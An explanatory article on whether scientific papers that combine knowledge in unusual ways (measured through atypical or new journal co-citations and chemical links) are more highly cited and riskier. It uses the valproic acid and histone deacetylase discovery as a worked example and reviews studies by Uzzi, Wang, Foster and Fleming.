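# Unusual combinations of knowledge and the risks and rewards of novel research

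## What does it mean to combine knowledge in a new way?

Recombination means making something new by joining existing pieces of knowledge. Economists have long used the idea, and it applies readily to science. For example, a researcher may apply a method from one field to a problem in another, or compare two bodies of findings, and see something that specialists in either had missed. Databases of scientific papers record what each paper cites, so researchers can now look for such combinations across millions of papers and check what became of them. The results matter to research funders because, if unusual combinations fail more often than ordinary work but also produce more of the great successes, a funder who avoids the failures will lose some of the successes.

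### An epilepsy drug and a gene-silencing enzyme

Valproic acid is a simple fatty acid that chemists first used as a solvent and doctors now prescribe for epilepsy and bipolar disorder. Researchers discovered by chance in 1963 that it prevents seizures (López-Muñoz, Shen and colleagues, 2018, *A History of the Pharmacological Treatment of Bipolar Disorder*), and the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for mania in 1995. By 2001, the drug had been studied extensively. Researchers had a candidate pathway for its effect on seizures, and they knew several of the molecules that lithium, the standard treatment for bipolar disorder, acts on. They also knew which features of valproic acid matter for the birth defects it can cause, but nobody knew what the drug itself acted on inside the cell.

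A separate literature dealt with histones, the proteins that DNA winds around in the cell nucleus. Cells attach small chemical tags, called acetyl groups, to the histones, which loosens the packing so that the cell can read the genes there. Enzymes called histone deacetylases remove these tags, which tends to silence the genes. Seto and Yoshida (2014), in *Erasers of Histone Acetylation*, trace the first sign of such an enzyme to an extract of calf thymus in 1969, but biochemists did not isolate and clone one until 1996. Fewer than 100 papers on the subject had appeared by then, and more than 15,000 followed in the next two decades. So when somebody eventually combined the two bodies of knowledge, this one was barely five years old, and anyone with the same idea in 1990 would have had much less to work with.

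Phiel, Zhang and colleagues (2001), in *Histone deacetylase is a direct target of valproic acid*, connected valproic acid to histone deacetylases. Valproic acid, like lithium, switches on genes controlled by a signalling pathway called Wnt. If deacetylases keep genes switched off, a drug that blocks deacetylases should switch those genes on, so the group tested whether valproic acid blocks these enzymes. They compared it with trichostatin A, a compound that biologists already used to block them. At the levels doctors aim for in patients, valproic acid had the same effect on histones in cultured cells as trichostatin A did, and the two compounds produced very similar malformations in vertebrate embryos. The most telling result was that chemical relatives of valproic acid that do not cause birth defects did not block the enzyme either, which linked blocking the enzyme to the defects. The group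 was more tentative about bipolar disorder, proposing only that the mechanism could explain why the drug works.

The finding had uses well outside psychiatry, in cancer research and virology. Biologists knew that deacetylase inhibitors can stop cancer cells from multiplying and push them to mature, and patients had tolerated valproic acid for decades. In December of the same year, *Valproic acid defines a novel class of HDAC inhibitors* (2001) reported the same inhibition, along with reduced tumour growth in animals. Jones, Gunderson and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking into HIV-1’s Epigenetic Vault*, call the Phiel paper a landmark because it offered an explanation for why valproic acid made infected cells in culture produce more HIV. Researchers had at first attributed this to falling levels of glutathione, an antioxidant. After 2001 they could suppose instead that the drug loosens the packing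 around dormant viral DNA, and that it might be used to activate the dormant virus.

Both ideas have disappointed as treatments so far. In a first small HIV trial, infected resting immune cells became rarer in all but one participant, but Jones and colleagues report that in later trials any reduction did not last. They suspect that the drug is too weak, since other inhibitors work at concentrations thousands of times lower. For leukaemia, *DECIDER-2* (Grishina, Schmoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier randomised trial in which 200 older patients received a standard drug alone or with valproate, retinoic acid or both. Valproate had no effect on response or survival. The 2026 review *Implementation of Natural Products and Derivatives in Acute Myeloid Leukemia Management* still rates valproic acid as safe and effective, particularly in combination with retinoic acid and similar drugs.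 The randomised trial deserves more weight here because its design could separate the effects of the two drugs, and the benefit was associated with retinoic acid.

Whether the combination succeeded therefore depends on how one measures success. The paper explained how an old drug works and led to much research. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) uses it to illustrate its concept of novelty and places it among the 1% most cited papers in its field. But patients with leukaemia or HIV have gained little from it.

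### The theory of recombination

Wang and colleagues draw on a tradition that goes back to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described innovation in the first half of the twentieth century as new combinations of existing things. In 1982, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter extended the claim to art, science and practical life, where they thought novelty consists largely of rearranging existing ideas and materials. In science, some of those materials are in the published literature, while others are in laboratory equipment or the unwritten know-how of the people who do the work.

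In *Recombinant Growth*, Martin Weitzman (1998) modeled mathematically how new ideas arise from reconfiguring old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. Among *n* ideas there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs: 45 for 10 ideas, 4,950 for 100, and 499,500 for 1,000. Each pairing that works becomes a new idea that researchers can pair with all the others, so the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of ideas. Most pairs are worthless, and researchers have to find out which. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by generating ideas than by processing a glut of potential ones into usable form. More than twenty years later, the economist Charles Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, was still asking what had become of the insight that combinatorics should matter.

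If nobody can try every pair, researchers have to choose between combinations they know and ones they don't. In 1991 James March, who studied how organisations learn, gave these options their usual names, exploitation and exploration. Exploitation means using existing knowledge in ways people already understand, and exploration means searching for new ways to use it. According to March, exploration offers a better chance of a major breakthrough but also a substantial risk of getting nowhere.

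A familiar combination of knowledge is likely to carry less risk and offer less reward than an untried one, because earlier researchers have already explored it. They have dropped the versions that did not work and published the ones that did, so a newcomer who follows them will probably get some result. But they have also had the first chance at the gains. Nobody has done this sorting for an untried combination. It may be untried because it is useless or because nobody happened to know both halves, and it can be hard to tell which in advance.

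A wider spread of citations can produce more big successes without raising the average. Suppose that 100 ordinary papers earn 10 citations each, while of 100 exploratory papers, 90 earn 2 citations each and 10 earn 82 each. Both groups average 10 citations, but all of the most cited and least cited papers are exploratory. So if novel papers are over-represented among the great successes, they may still do no better than other papers on average, and could do worse.

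### How a reference list records a combination

To test these ideas, researchers need a record of what knowledge went into each paper. They usually use the reference list. It is an imperfect record because authors cite for many reasons, but it exists in standard form for millions of papers. The basic unit is the co-citation, a pair of sources that appear in the same list. A paper with 4 references contains 6 co-citations, one for each possible pair.

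Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2017), in *How Atypical Combinations of Scientific Ideas Are Related to Impact*, work through a 1995 article on tropical cyclones over the South China Sea. The article has 22 references, but only 10 are to papers in the Web of Science, the citation database they use, so they exclude the rest, including books. The 10 remaining references make 45 pairs. The researchers then replace each cited paper with the journal that published it, using the journal as a rough stand-in for an area of knowledge. The article cites one paper from *Nature* and two from *Monthly Weather Review*, so it pairs those two journals twice.

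Researchers call a pair of journals an atypical combination if papers cite the two together less often than chance would predict, and a new combination if no earlier paper cited them together. *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* form an atypical combination but not a new one. Mukherjee and colleagues count 2,226 instances of the pair, where chance would have produced about 3,779. The valproic acid paper cites 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and Wang and colleagues found that 9 of those had no precedent in their records, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*. Those 9 pairs were enough to put the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty.

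The same databases supply the usual measure of a paper's success, which is the number of later papers that cite it. Most papers collect a few citations and a small number collect a great many. This is partly because researchers find papers through the reference lists of other papers, so new authors keep finding papers that already have many citations and cite them in turn. Papers also differ in how many people could use them. A widely applicable laboratory method, for example, has a far larger potential audience than a result about one species of beetle.

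A few very highly cited papers can move the average of counts like these, so it is a poor guide to the typical paper. Researchers therefore often count hit papers, meaning papers in the top few per cent by citations. Wang and colleagues set the threshold at the top 1% of papers from the same field and year, but others use different thresholds. Researchers also have to choose a citation window, the number of years after publication over which they count citations. A paper that misses the top group in a short window may reach it in a longer one.

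Researchers often report results about hit papers as odds, which are easy to misread as probabilities. A probability is the share of all cases in which something happens. Odds are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it does not, so a probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*). Suppose an ordinary paper has a 1% probability of becoming a hit, and a novel paper has 50% higher odds. The ordinary paper's odds are 1 to 99 and the novel paper's are 1.5 to 99, a probability of just under 1.5%. More than 98 in every 100 novel papers would still fail to become hits. For rare events, a 50% rise in odds is nearly the same as a 50% rise in probability. The difference grows as events become more common, and the same rise in odds takes a probability of 50% only to 60%.

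### Novel papers, interdisciplinary papers, newcomers and breakthroughs

A paper is novel, in the sense used here, if it combines knowledge in an atypical or new way, which anyone with the right database could establish on the day of publication. Discussions of original research tend to confuse novelty with breakthroughs, which depend on what the research leads to and may take years to recognise. Plenty of novel papers lead nowhere, and, as Wang and colleagues point out, many breakthroughs come from cumulative, incremental work that follows somebody's novel idea.

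Interdisciplinarity means drawing on several disciplines, whether or not anyone has combined them before. A biochemist who cites both chemistry and biology journals combines disciplines that thousands of others combine every year. About 96% of the new journal pairs that Wang and colleagues identified in papers from 2001 joined journals from different disciplines, but fewer than 8% of all the cross-disciplinary pairs were new.

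Being new to a field is also different from combining knowledge in a new way, because it describes a person's career. Wang and colleagues mention Leo Szilard, a physicist who moved into biology, as an example of an outsider who may bring exceptional insight from another field. But a newcomer can also write a paper that any established biologist might have written, and someone who has spent a whole career in one department may be the first to notice a connection between a psychiatric drug and a gene-silencing enzyme.

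Breakthroughs also come from new instruments, new observations and the discovery of new species, not only from recombination. Dueñas-González, García-López and colleagues (2008), in *The prince and the pauper. A tale of anticancer targeted agents*, reviewed ordinary drugs that might also act against tumours, and found that for most of them the clues had come from serendipity and from new insight into the molecular pathology of cancer. The valproic acid combination of 2001 rested on two discoveries of this kind. In 1963, somebody noticed that valproic acid, then used as a solvent, stopped seizures. In 1996, as Seto and Yoshida recount, Stuart Schreiber isolated the first human deacetylase with a purpose-built tool that used trapoxin, a compound that inhibits the enzyme, as bait. A search for unusual pairs of references would not necessarily have picked out either discovery.

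## Are papers that cite unusual combinations more likely to be highly cited?

On average they are, and the most successful are otherwise very conventional. The main evidence comes from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), which examined 17.9 million papers published between 1950 and 2000 in every field covered by the Web of Science. Among papers that paired their sources in mostly familiar ways but included a minority of atypical combinations, about 9% became highly cited, compared with 5% of all papers. Papers that had atypical combinations but were less conventional overall did barely better than average.

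### Measuring how unusual a pair is

Counting how often two journals are cited together is not enough to tell whether the pair is unusual. *Nature* receives so many citations that it would often appear in the same reference list as *Monthly Weather Review* even if authors picked their sources at random. The researchers therefore shuffled the citations in the whole database to estimate how often each pair would occur by chance.

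Suppose one paper from 1995 cites a 1990 chemistry paper, and another from 1995 cites a 1990 economics paper. The algorithm swaps these citations, so that each 1995 paper now cites the other's source. It allows a swap only if the two citing papers come from the same year and the two cited papers do too. Every paper keeps the same number of references and receives the same number of citations in each year, but the swaps remove the link between a paper's subject and the subjects of its sources. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the procedure in more detail and note that there is no proof of how many swaps this takes. To save computing time, they used fewer than the 100 swaps per citation that others recommend, but earlier tests had found no trace of the original pattern after the number they used.

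The group made ten shuffled versions of the database, each with 302 million citations, and counted the journal pairs in them. With 15,613 journals, about 122 million pairs were possible. Each pair then received a z-score for each year:

z = (actual count − average count in the shuffled versions) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled counts

The standard deviation measures how much the count varies from one shuffled version to the next. Pairs with a z-score above zero are conventional, and those with a z-score below zero are atypical. In 1995, *Nature* and *Monthly Weather Review* fell about 1,553 short of their expected count, and the standard deviation was about 63, so their z-score is −24.6. *Nature* and the *Journal of Climate* appeared together only somewhat more often than that pair, 2,720 times, but shuffling produced 1,392, which gives a z-score of 47.3. A journal can have both conventional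 and atypical partners. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z-score of 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

The shuffled literature has no disciplines, so most real pairs look very conventional by comparison. Two papers from *Monthly Weather Review* appeared in the same reference list 28,685 times in 1995, against an expected 69, because meteorologists mostly cite meteorology. Critics have questioned whether the shuffled literature is the right baseline. Uzzi and colleagues checked their measure by confirming that pairs within a discipline had higher z-scores than pairs across disciplines, but only 40.1% of the cross-disciplinary pairs in the 1990s were atypical.

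Each pair in a paper has its own z-score, so the researchers summarized each paper with two numbers. The median describes the paper's typical pair and measures the paper's conventionality. The 10th percentile describes its more unusual pairs. A paper has tail novelty if its 10th percentile is below zero, meaning that roughly a tenth or more of its pairs are atypical. In the 1990s about 41% of papers had tail novelty. But very few were unusual throughout. Half of all papers had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero.

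### Hit rates for four kinds of paper

Uzzi and colleagues divided the papers published from 1990 to 2000 into four classes, based on whether a paper was highly conventional and whether it had tail novelty. They called a paper highly conventional if its median was in the upper half of all medians. They counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% of the whole database by citations over the eight years after publication.

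| Class of paper | Share of all papers | Hit rate within the class | Share of all hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| High conventionality and tail novelty | 6.7% | 9.11% | 12% |
| High conventionality only | 44% | 5.82% | 51% |
| Tail novelty only | 26% | 5.33% | 28% |
| Neither | 23% | 2.05% | 9% |

The last column is the product of the two before it and is approximate. The article lists the shares of papers by bar colour in a chart, so the match between shares and classes is partly inferred. The green bar, with 6.7% of papers, is the class with both features. Highly conventional papers make up half the total by definition, so the class with high conventionality only must be the one with 44%. The colours in a later chart by the same team suggest that 23% of papers had neither feature, which leaves 26% with tail novelty only. The overall hit rate then comes to 5.0%, as it should. Swapping the 23%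 and the 26% would change no figure in the last column by more than three points. These shares put 33% of papers in the two classes with tail novelty, but the article elsewhere gives 41% for the 1990s, a discrepancy that is harder to resolve.

Papers with tail novelty have a hit rate about 3.3 percentage points higher, whether or not they are highly conventional. The rate rises from 5.82% to 9.11% among highly conventional papers, and from 2.05% to 5.33% among the rest. High conventionality goes with a slightly larger difference, about 3.8 points, with or without tail novelty. In percentage points, then, neither seems to make the other more valuable, although Uzzi and colleagues emphasise the balance between them. In relative terms, tail novelty makes more difference to the less conventional papers, whose hit rate is 2.6 times as high with it, compared with 1.6 times for highly conventional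 papers.

Across all levels of conventionality, about 6.1% of papers with tail novelty became hits, only slightly above the 5% base rate, compared with 4.5% of papers without it. This advantage of 1.6 points is about half as large as the one between papers of similar conventionality. It is smaller because about four in five papers with tail novelty are in the less conventional half, which lowers the hit rate for the group as a whole.

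The class of papers with the highest hit rate produced only about one in eight of all hits because it was so small, and more than 90% of its papers never became hits. Papers with high conventionality and no tail novelty produced about half of all hits because there were so many of them.

A paper can be labeled "low conventionality" even if its typical pair is far more common than chance would predict. When the midpoint is near 100, for example, a paper with a median of 60 falls in the lower half. Papers made up mainly of atypical combinations are less than 3% of the total, so the table provides little evidence about them.

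The researchers also sorted papers into eleven bands of conventionality. The hit rate rose with conventionality up to the 85th to 95th percentile, then fell among the most conventional papers. The pattern held for papers with and without tail novelty.

### Do the results hold across fields and decades?

Researchers in some fields cite far more than researchers in others. If papers in those fields also had more tail novelty, novel papers would look more successful in the database as a whole even if novelty made no difference within any field. Uzzi and colleagues therefore ran regressions that compare papers with others in the same field. They divided papers into 33 groups, using the eleven bands of conventionality and three sizes of author team, and excluded papers with fewer than ten references in the database. Within each group, they used a paper's field and whether it had tail novelty to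 predict whether it would be a hit. Papers with tail novelty were more likely to be hits in all 33 groups, and larger teams did better at almost every mix of novelty and convention.

The class with both features had the highest hit rate in every decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, whether the researchers defined hits as the top 1%, 5% or 10% of papers. They got similar results when they measured tail novelty at the 1st, 5th or 20th percentile of a paper's z-scores instead of the 10th. The association disappeared beyond the 30th percentile, so success seems to go with having a minority of atypical combinations rather than many.

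The results for individual fields are less uniform. Uzzi and colleagues call the pattern "nearly universal", but when they ranked the four classes within each of 243 fields, the class with both tail novelty and high conventionality came first in 64.4% of them. Tail novelty only came first in 20.3%, and high conventionality only in 9.7%. The class with both features came third in only 3.6% of fields but last in 10.1%, which is odd. One possible explanation is that some small fields had so few papers of this kind that none became a hit. Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2015) say in *A New Method for Identifying Recombinations of Existing Knowledge* that the pattern holds in the fields with the most scientists, and therefore for the great majority of papers.

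Geography may be an exception. Only about 25% of geography papers in the 1980s and 1990s had tail novelty, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that mixing novel and conventional combinations does not lead to high impact in that field. But their evidence is that the top geography papers receive fewer citations than the top papers in physics and economics. That gap could exist simply because fewer people write papers that cite geography. Testing their conclusion would require comparing geography papers with each other.

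*Co-citations in context* (2019) reports a more direct test that used a different method of randomising citations and accounted for papers' disciplines. Across the Web of Science as a whole, papers with both features again had the highest hit rate. In immunology and in metabolism research, however, success was strongly associated with conventionality but not with novelty. In applied physics, novelty mattered more than conventionality, though the ranking was unstable. With hits defined as the top 10%, papers with only tail novelty did best in 1995, at 12.3% against 10.9% for papers with both features, but papers with both features did better than them in 1985 and 2005. The average for all science may therefore be a poor guide for a funder in one of these fields.

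### What later researchers found with the same method

In the largest replication so far, *The geography of novel and atypical research*, Ke, Pan and Mao (2025) applied the method to nearly 38 million papers from 1950 to 2019. They used a different database, Microsoft Academic Graph. For the 1990s, they found almost the same share of papers in each of the four classes as Uzzi and colleagues had. The class with both features again had the highest hit rate, but the rate was 7.85% instead of 9.11%, or about 1.6 times the average instead of 1.8. Ke and colleagues suggest that their larger sample may have changed which papers count as hits.

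The advantage has also shrunk over time. In the same database, the hit rate of this class fell from 9.08% in the 1960s to 7.37% in the 2000s, while the base rate stayed at 5% by definition. A figure from the 1990s therefore probably overstates the advantage for more recent papers. Ke and colleagues suggest that a paper's links to an established canon may now matter more for getting into the top group.

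Tail novelty may be getting slightly rarer. Mukherjee and colleagues (2015) report that science became more conventional in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but the last change was tiny: the share of papers with tail novelty fell from 40.8% in the 1980s to 40.7% in the 1990s. Country totals from Ke and colleagues imply a share of about 38% for 1990 to 2019, although the comparison is rough because they used a different database.

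Ke and colleagues wanted the classification mainly to compare countries. Between 1990 and 2019, China produced 8.7% of all papers but 11.4% of those with both high conventionality and tail novelty. The shares were 27.2% and 29.1% for the United States, and 6.5% and 5.6% for the United Kingdom. Some of these differences reflect what each country studies. About 15% of chemistry papers in the 2010s had both features, more than in any other discipline, and China was overrepresented in only a few disciplines, mainly materials science and chemistry.

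Other researchers have used the z-scores differently. *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition* (2025) reverses the sign of the 10th percentile to measure novelty on a sliding scale instead of as a yes-or-no category. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) looks at a different outcome, whether a paper disrupts earlier work, roughly by drawing later citations away from it. It found that disruption was most likely among papers whose typical pair was itself atypical. The four hit rates provide little information about these rare papers, but a funder looking for new directions might care about them more than about the most cited class.

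According to *International Research Collaboration* (2018), Kevin Boyack and Richard Klavans had already reproduced the results in 2014 with a different statistic for journal pairs, although they argued that differences between disciplines distort the measure. Evidence from patents is less favourable to novelty. Ke and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Lee Fleming, which found that less familiar combinations of technologies received fewer citations on average, but that their citation counts varied more. This does not contradict the results for papers, because a group can have a lower average and still produce more hits.

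### Would adding unusual references raise a paper's impact?

None of these studies shows that adding an unusual reference would make a paper more highly cited. Suppose a paper has 14 references, all from journals that usually appear together, and the author adds one from a distant field that forms an atypical combination with each of the others. The list now contains 105 pairs, 14 of which (13%) are atypical. The paper now has tail novelty, and its median has hardly changed. If it was already highly conventional, it has moved from a class with a hit rate of 5.82% to one with a hit rate of 9.11%. But the research is the same, so there is little reason to expect more people to cite it.

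Many things could affect both what researchers cite and how often others cite them. People who read widely may find more distant sources and also write better papers. A laboratory method that draws on several fields may find users in all of them. Authors who expect a broad audience may cite more broadly to reach it. Ke and colleagues point out that citations also depend on the reputation of the author and the prestige of the institution and the journal. The main regressions of Uzzi and colleagues compare papers of similar conventionality and team size within a field, but they do not adjust for these other differences. They include only papers with at least ten references but do not otherwise adjust for the length of the reference list.

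The publication process could create part of the association. The database contains only papers that journals accepted. If referees demand more from papers that combine distant subjects, the weaker ones will be missing, and those that remain will be unusually good for reasons unrelated to their combinations.

The advantage of conventional papers is just as hard to interpret. Readers may absorb a new idea more easily in a familiar setting. Uzzi and colleagues note that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, not the calculus he had recently developed. Darwin, similarly, began *On the Origin of Species* with the breeding of dogs, cattle and birds. But they also suggest that conventional papers may benefit from being in the mainstream, where most scientists work. A paper on a busy topic has more potential readers, and it will also cite pairs of journals that many other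 papers cite. An author with an odd idea could gain by presenting it more conventionally if the first explanation is right, but this would help much less if the second is right, because the author would need a more popular topic.

In their 2015 article, Mukherjee and colleagues followed the unusual journal pairs from the top 5% of papers published in 1980 over the next 20 years. On average the pairs remained atypical, so a typical hit paper did not make its combination of journals commonplace. But the pairs' z-scores spread out, and some pairs became conventional. Since the study followed only pairs from hit papers, we can't tell whether those pairs caught on more often than the ones in papers that few people cited.

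The same article recommends the mix of novelty and convention to businesses, suggesting that companies could use this mix to predict a patent's value and that computer games with a small novel component may be more popular. An association is enough for prediction if it also holds for patents and games, but advice on how to design a game or write a paper requires knowing what causes success. Comparing papers by the same author would help, because it would remove lasting differences in ability. It would be even better to find an event that led some researchers to combine distant fields for reasons unrelated to their talent or topic, and compare their later papers with those of similar researchers whom the event did not affect.

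## Is novel research riskier, and is it recognised later?

Testing whether unusual combinations also fail more often requires the whole range of citation counts, because hit rates count only successes. It also requires a citation window long enough for slow successes to show up. Among papers from 2001, the most novel 1% were more likely than comparable papers to be in the top tenth of their fields by citations, but also more likely to be in the bottom tenth. They took about four years to overtake the others at the very top of the citation rankings. The evidence for the extra successes is much stronger than the evidence for the extra failures.

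### Unfamiliar combinations in patents

Patent offices usually file an invention under several narrow subclasses of technology. Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, treated each subclass as a component and each patent as a combination of components. He measured the familiarity of components and combinations by how often and how recently earlier patents had used them, and a patent's usefulness by its later citations. Patents with unfamiliar combinations received fewer citations on average, but their citation counts varied more, which left room for both failures and breakthroughs.

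Fleming expected familiar components to make inventions more predictable too. AcaWiki's *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, a summary of the article on a wiki for academic papers, lists this as the only one of his five hypotheses that failed. Inventions made from familiar components did receive more citations, but their citation counts became more variable once the components had been reused enough. Refining a familiar combination made inventions more useful and more predictable, although heavy cumulative use of the same combination made them less useful. According to the summary, the results suggest that the most effective inventions join familiar components in very new ways. That may be true of the best inventions, and it resembles the mix of novelty and convention among hit papers, but familiar combinations did better on average.

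### New relationships between chemicals

Combinations of knowledge can be traced through the chemicals that articles study, as well as through reference lists and patent subclasses. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) used the chemicals that indexers at the US National Library of Medicine had assigned to about 6.5 million abstracts. (The figures are from the 2013 preprint, and the journal version appeared in 2015.) They counted two chemicals in the same article as linked, then examined what each article added to the network of links from earlier years. An article could repeat a known link, make a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical that nobody had studied before, which they call a jump.

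They also grouped chemicals that often appear together into clusters, which roughly correspond to subfields. A link within a cluster is a consolidation and a link between clusters is a bridge. For instance, a 2007 article showed that a small protein fragment protects nerve cells from a toxin called kainic acid. Both chemicals belonged to the same neurobiology cluster and nobody had linked them before, so this was a new consolidation. Links can be incidental, however, because two chemicals may appear in the same article without having much to do with each other.

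Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links repeated earlier ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps. The mix hardly changed, even though untried links went from 22 times as numerous as known links to 188 times. Most of the untried links are no doubt worthless, but Foster and colleagues argue that scientists still left many opportunities unexplored and focused more on established relationships as knowledge grew.

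Rarer strategies tended to earn more citations on average, the reverse of Fleming's result for patents. Over the three years after publication, articles that only repeated known links averaged 8.38 citations, those with a new link but no new chemical averaged 11.00, and those with a new chemical averaged 12.90. Rarity accounted for 29% of the variation among 100 averages, one for each of the five strategies in each of 20 years. Because it describes averages, this figure is weak evidence of how well anyone could predict a single paper's citations.

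Citations to articles with rare strategies also had a higher standard deviation, and Foster and colleagues conclude that such work was more often ignored. The standard deviation alone cannot establish this, because it can rise with the average. Jump articles received 54% more citations on average than repeat articles. If every jump article had received exactly 54% more citations than a matching repeat article, the standard deviation would also have been 54% higher, but no more articles would have been ignored. A test of risk has to account for this difference in averages.

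The worst outcome for a project is that it never produces a paper, and publication records can't be used to measure how often that happens. Foster and colleagues instead calculated how often risky projects would have to produce a paper to be worth as much as repeat projects. If a scientist cares only about average citations, a strategy's value is its chance of publication multiplied by the average citations of the resulting papers. A new-link project then breaks even with a repeat project if its chance of publication is 76% as high (8.38 ÷ 11.00, the ratio of their average citations). For a jump, the figure is 65%. If 80% of repeat projects led to a paper, about 61% of new-link projects and 52% of jumps would have to do so to break even.

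Foster and colleagues think the true success rates are lower than this, and they state in their abstract that the additional reward does not compensate for the additional risk. This conclusion relies on their judgement about failures they had no data on. The three-year citation window may also understate the reward if some of it comes later. Still, a scientist who needs to publish steadily has reason to be cautious. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) gives the example of a young researcher under pressure to publish, who will prefer incremental experiments because journals are more likely to accept them.

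Some scientists take the risk anyway, and Foster and colleagues suggest that they do it for the chance of exceptional recognition. They collected 241,176 articles that 7,594 winners of 137 prizes in biology, medicine and chemistry had published in the 30 years before their prize. Prize winners' articles contained more jumps and new consolidations than the literature as a whole, and so did the most cited articles. The differences were small in absolute terms but substantial relative to how rare these strategies are. The increase was greatest for jumps and new consolidations, and smaller for new bridges, which come closest to joining two distant bodies of knowledge. The prize winners may also have had better laboratories or more secure jobs, which would have made it easier both to take risks and to win prizes.

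### Scoring a paper by its new journal pairs

Wang and colleagues went back to reference lists, but they used a stricter test than atypicality. They counted only new combinations of journals, checking each pair against papers going back to 1980. Some new pairs are more surprising than others. Two neurology journals might never have appeared in the same reference list, simply because one of them is small, yet papers would cite both alongside the same well-known journals. The researchers therefore gave more weight to pairs with few partners in common:

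Novelty = sum, over all new journal pairs, of (1 − cosine similarity)

To calculate the cosine similarity, they listed how often papers from the previous three years had cited each journal together with every other journal. For two journals with lists *J*₁ and *J*₂:

cosine similarity = (*J*₁ · *J*₂) ÷ (‖*J*₁‖ × ‖*J*₂‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries. The bottom is the product of the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 0 if the journals have no partners in common and 1 if they have the same partners in the same proportions. Suppose papers have paired one journal 3, 0 and 5 times with three others, and a second journal 6, 2 and 3 times with the same three. The similarity is (18 + 0 + 15) ÷ (√34 × √49), or 0.81. If a paper then cites the two journals together for the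 first time, the pair adds only 0.19 to the paper's score.

To exclude trivial combinations, Wang and colleagues left out the less cited half of all journals and required that at least one other paper reuse the pair in the following three years. Because of the reuse rule, nobody can calculate a paper's final score until three years after publication, but the main results hold without that rule.

The valproic acid paper scores 6.89 for its nine new pairs. *Gene Expression* and the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry* had a similarity of 0.12, so that pair contributed 0.88. The other contributions ranged from 0.52 to 0.94. *Gene Expression*, cited for how histone deacetylases affect genes, appears in six of the nine pairs. This is typical of the measure, since a single reference from a distant field can form new pairs with several of the others.

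Only 11% of the 661,643 articles in the sample, all from 2001, made any new pair, and more than half of those made exactly one. By comparison, about 41% of papers from the 1990s had tail novelty. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field, and moderately novel if it made at least one new pair but scored below that. The median highly novel paper had seven new pairs.

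### How much riskier is a highly novel paper?

Wang and colleagues followed the citations for 15 years and compared papers from the same field, adjusting for the number of references, the number of authors and whether the authors worked in different countries. Their main test of risk uses a statistical model that estimates the average and the dispersion separately. The two are related by:

variance = mean + dispersion × mean²

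This model avoids the difficulty with the standard deviations in the chemistry study, because the dispersion would stay almost the same if every paper in a group received 54% more citations. Highly novel papers had 18% higher dispersion than papers with no new pair, and about 16% more citations on average.

An 18% rise in dispersion increases the standard deviation of citations by less than 18% if the average stays the same. Suppose the ordinary papers in a field average 20 citations with a dispersion of 1. The variance is 20 + 400 = 420, and the standard deviation is 20.5. With a dispersion of 1.18, the variance is 492 and the standard deviation is 22.2, about 8% more. If the average also rises by 16%, the standard deviation reaches 25.7, so most of the extra spread in this example comes from the higher average. But the higher dispersion still makes uncited papers more common. Under the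 model's distribution, 4.8% of the ordinary papers would have no citations, compared with 5.9% of the novel ones, even though the novel papers average more citations.

The researchers also found that highly novel papers had 18% higher odds than ordinary papers of landing in the top tenth of their field rather than the middle 80%, and 15% higher odds of landing in the bottom tenth rather than the middle 80%. If an ordinary paper has a 10% chance of each extreme, a highly novel one has about an 11.4% chance of reaching the top tenth and an 11.1% chance of falling in the bottom tenth.

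The estimate for the bottom tenth is much less certain. Its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 28%, compared with about 12% to 24% for the top tenth. The researchers also left 50 of the 251 fields out of the test because more than a tenth of the papers in those fields had no citations, which made it impossible to identify a bottom tenth. The results were similar when they put those fields back by choosing a tenth of the papers at random from those with the fewest citations. That is a reasonable solution, but it adds little information about failure in the fields where failure is most common.

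The gain was larger for hits, meaning papers in the top 1% of their field. Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of becoming hits, which would raise a 1% chance to about 1.56%. The raw difference was far bigger, with 3.14% of highly novel papers becoming hits, compared with 0.90% of papers with no new pair. The length of the reference list probably explains much of the gap, since a longer list has more pairs that could be new and papers with longer lists tend to be cited more. Because highly novel papers are so rare, they still accounted for only about 3% of all hits, while papers with no new pair accounted for about 80%.

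This does not apply to moderately novel papers, which make up most of the novel ones. Their dispersion was no different from that of papers without a new pair. They had 6% higher odds of reaching the top tenth and 5% lower odds of falling into the bottom tenth, so on this evidence they are slightly less risky than papers without a new pair. Wang and colleagues' case that novel research is risky therefore depends on about 1% of papers.

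The higher average also needs explaining, since Fleming found a lower one for patents. Results for papers conflict too. Wang and colleagues mention a 2012 study by Pierre Azoulay and others, which found that medical papers with more unusual pairs of subject headings received fewer citations. Selection may explain part of the difference between papers and patents. Referees screen papers for importance, whereas patent examiners mainly check that an invention is new and not obvious, so more weak combinations may survive among patents. The reuse rule may also have raised the average, because it excludes combinations that nobody followed up. Wang and colleagues list ten main results that hold without the rule, but the higher average is not among them.

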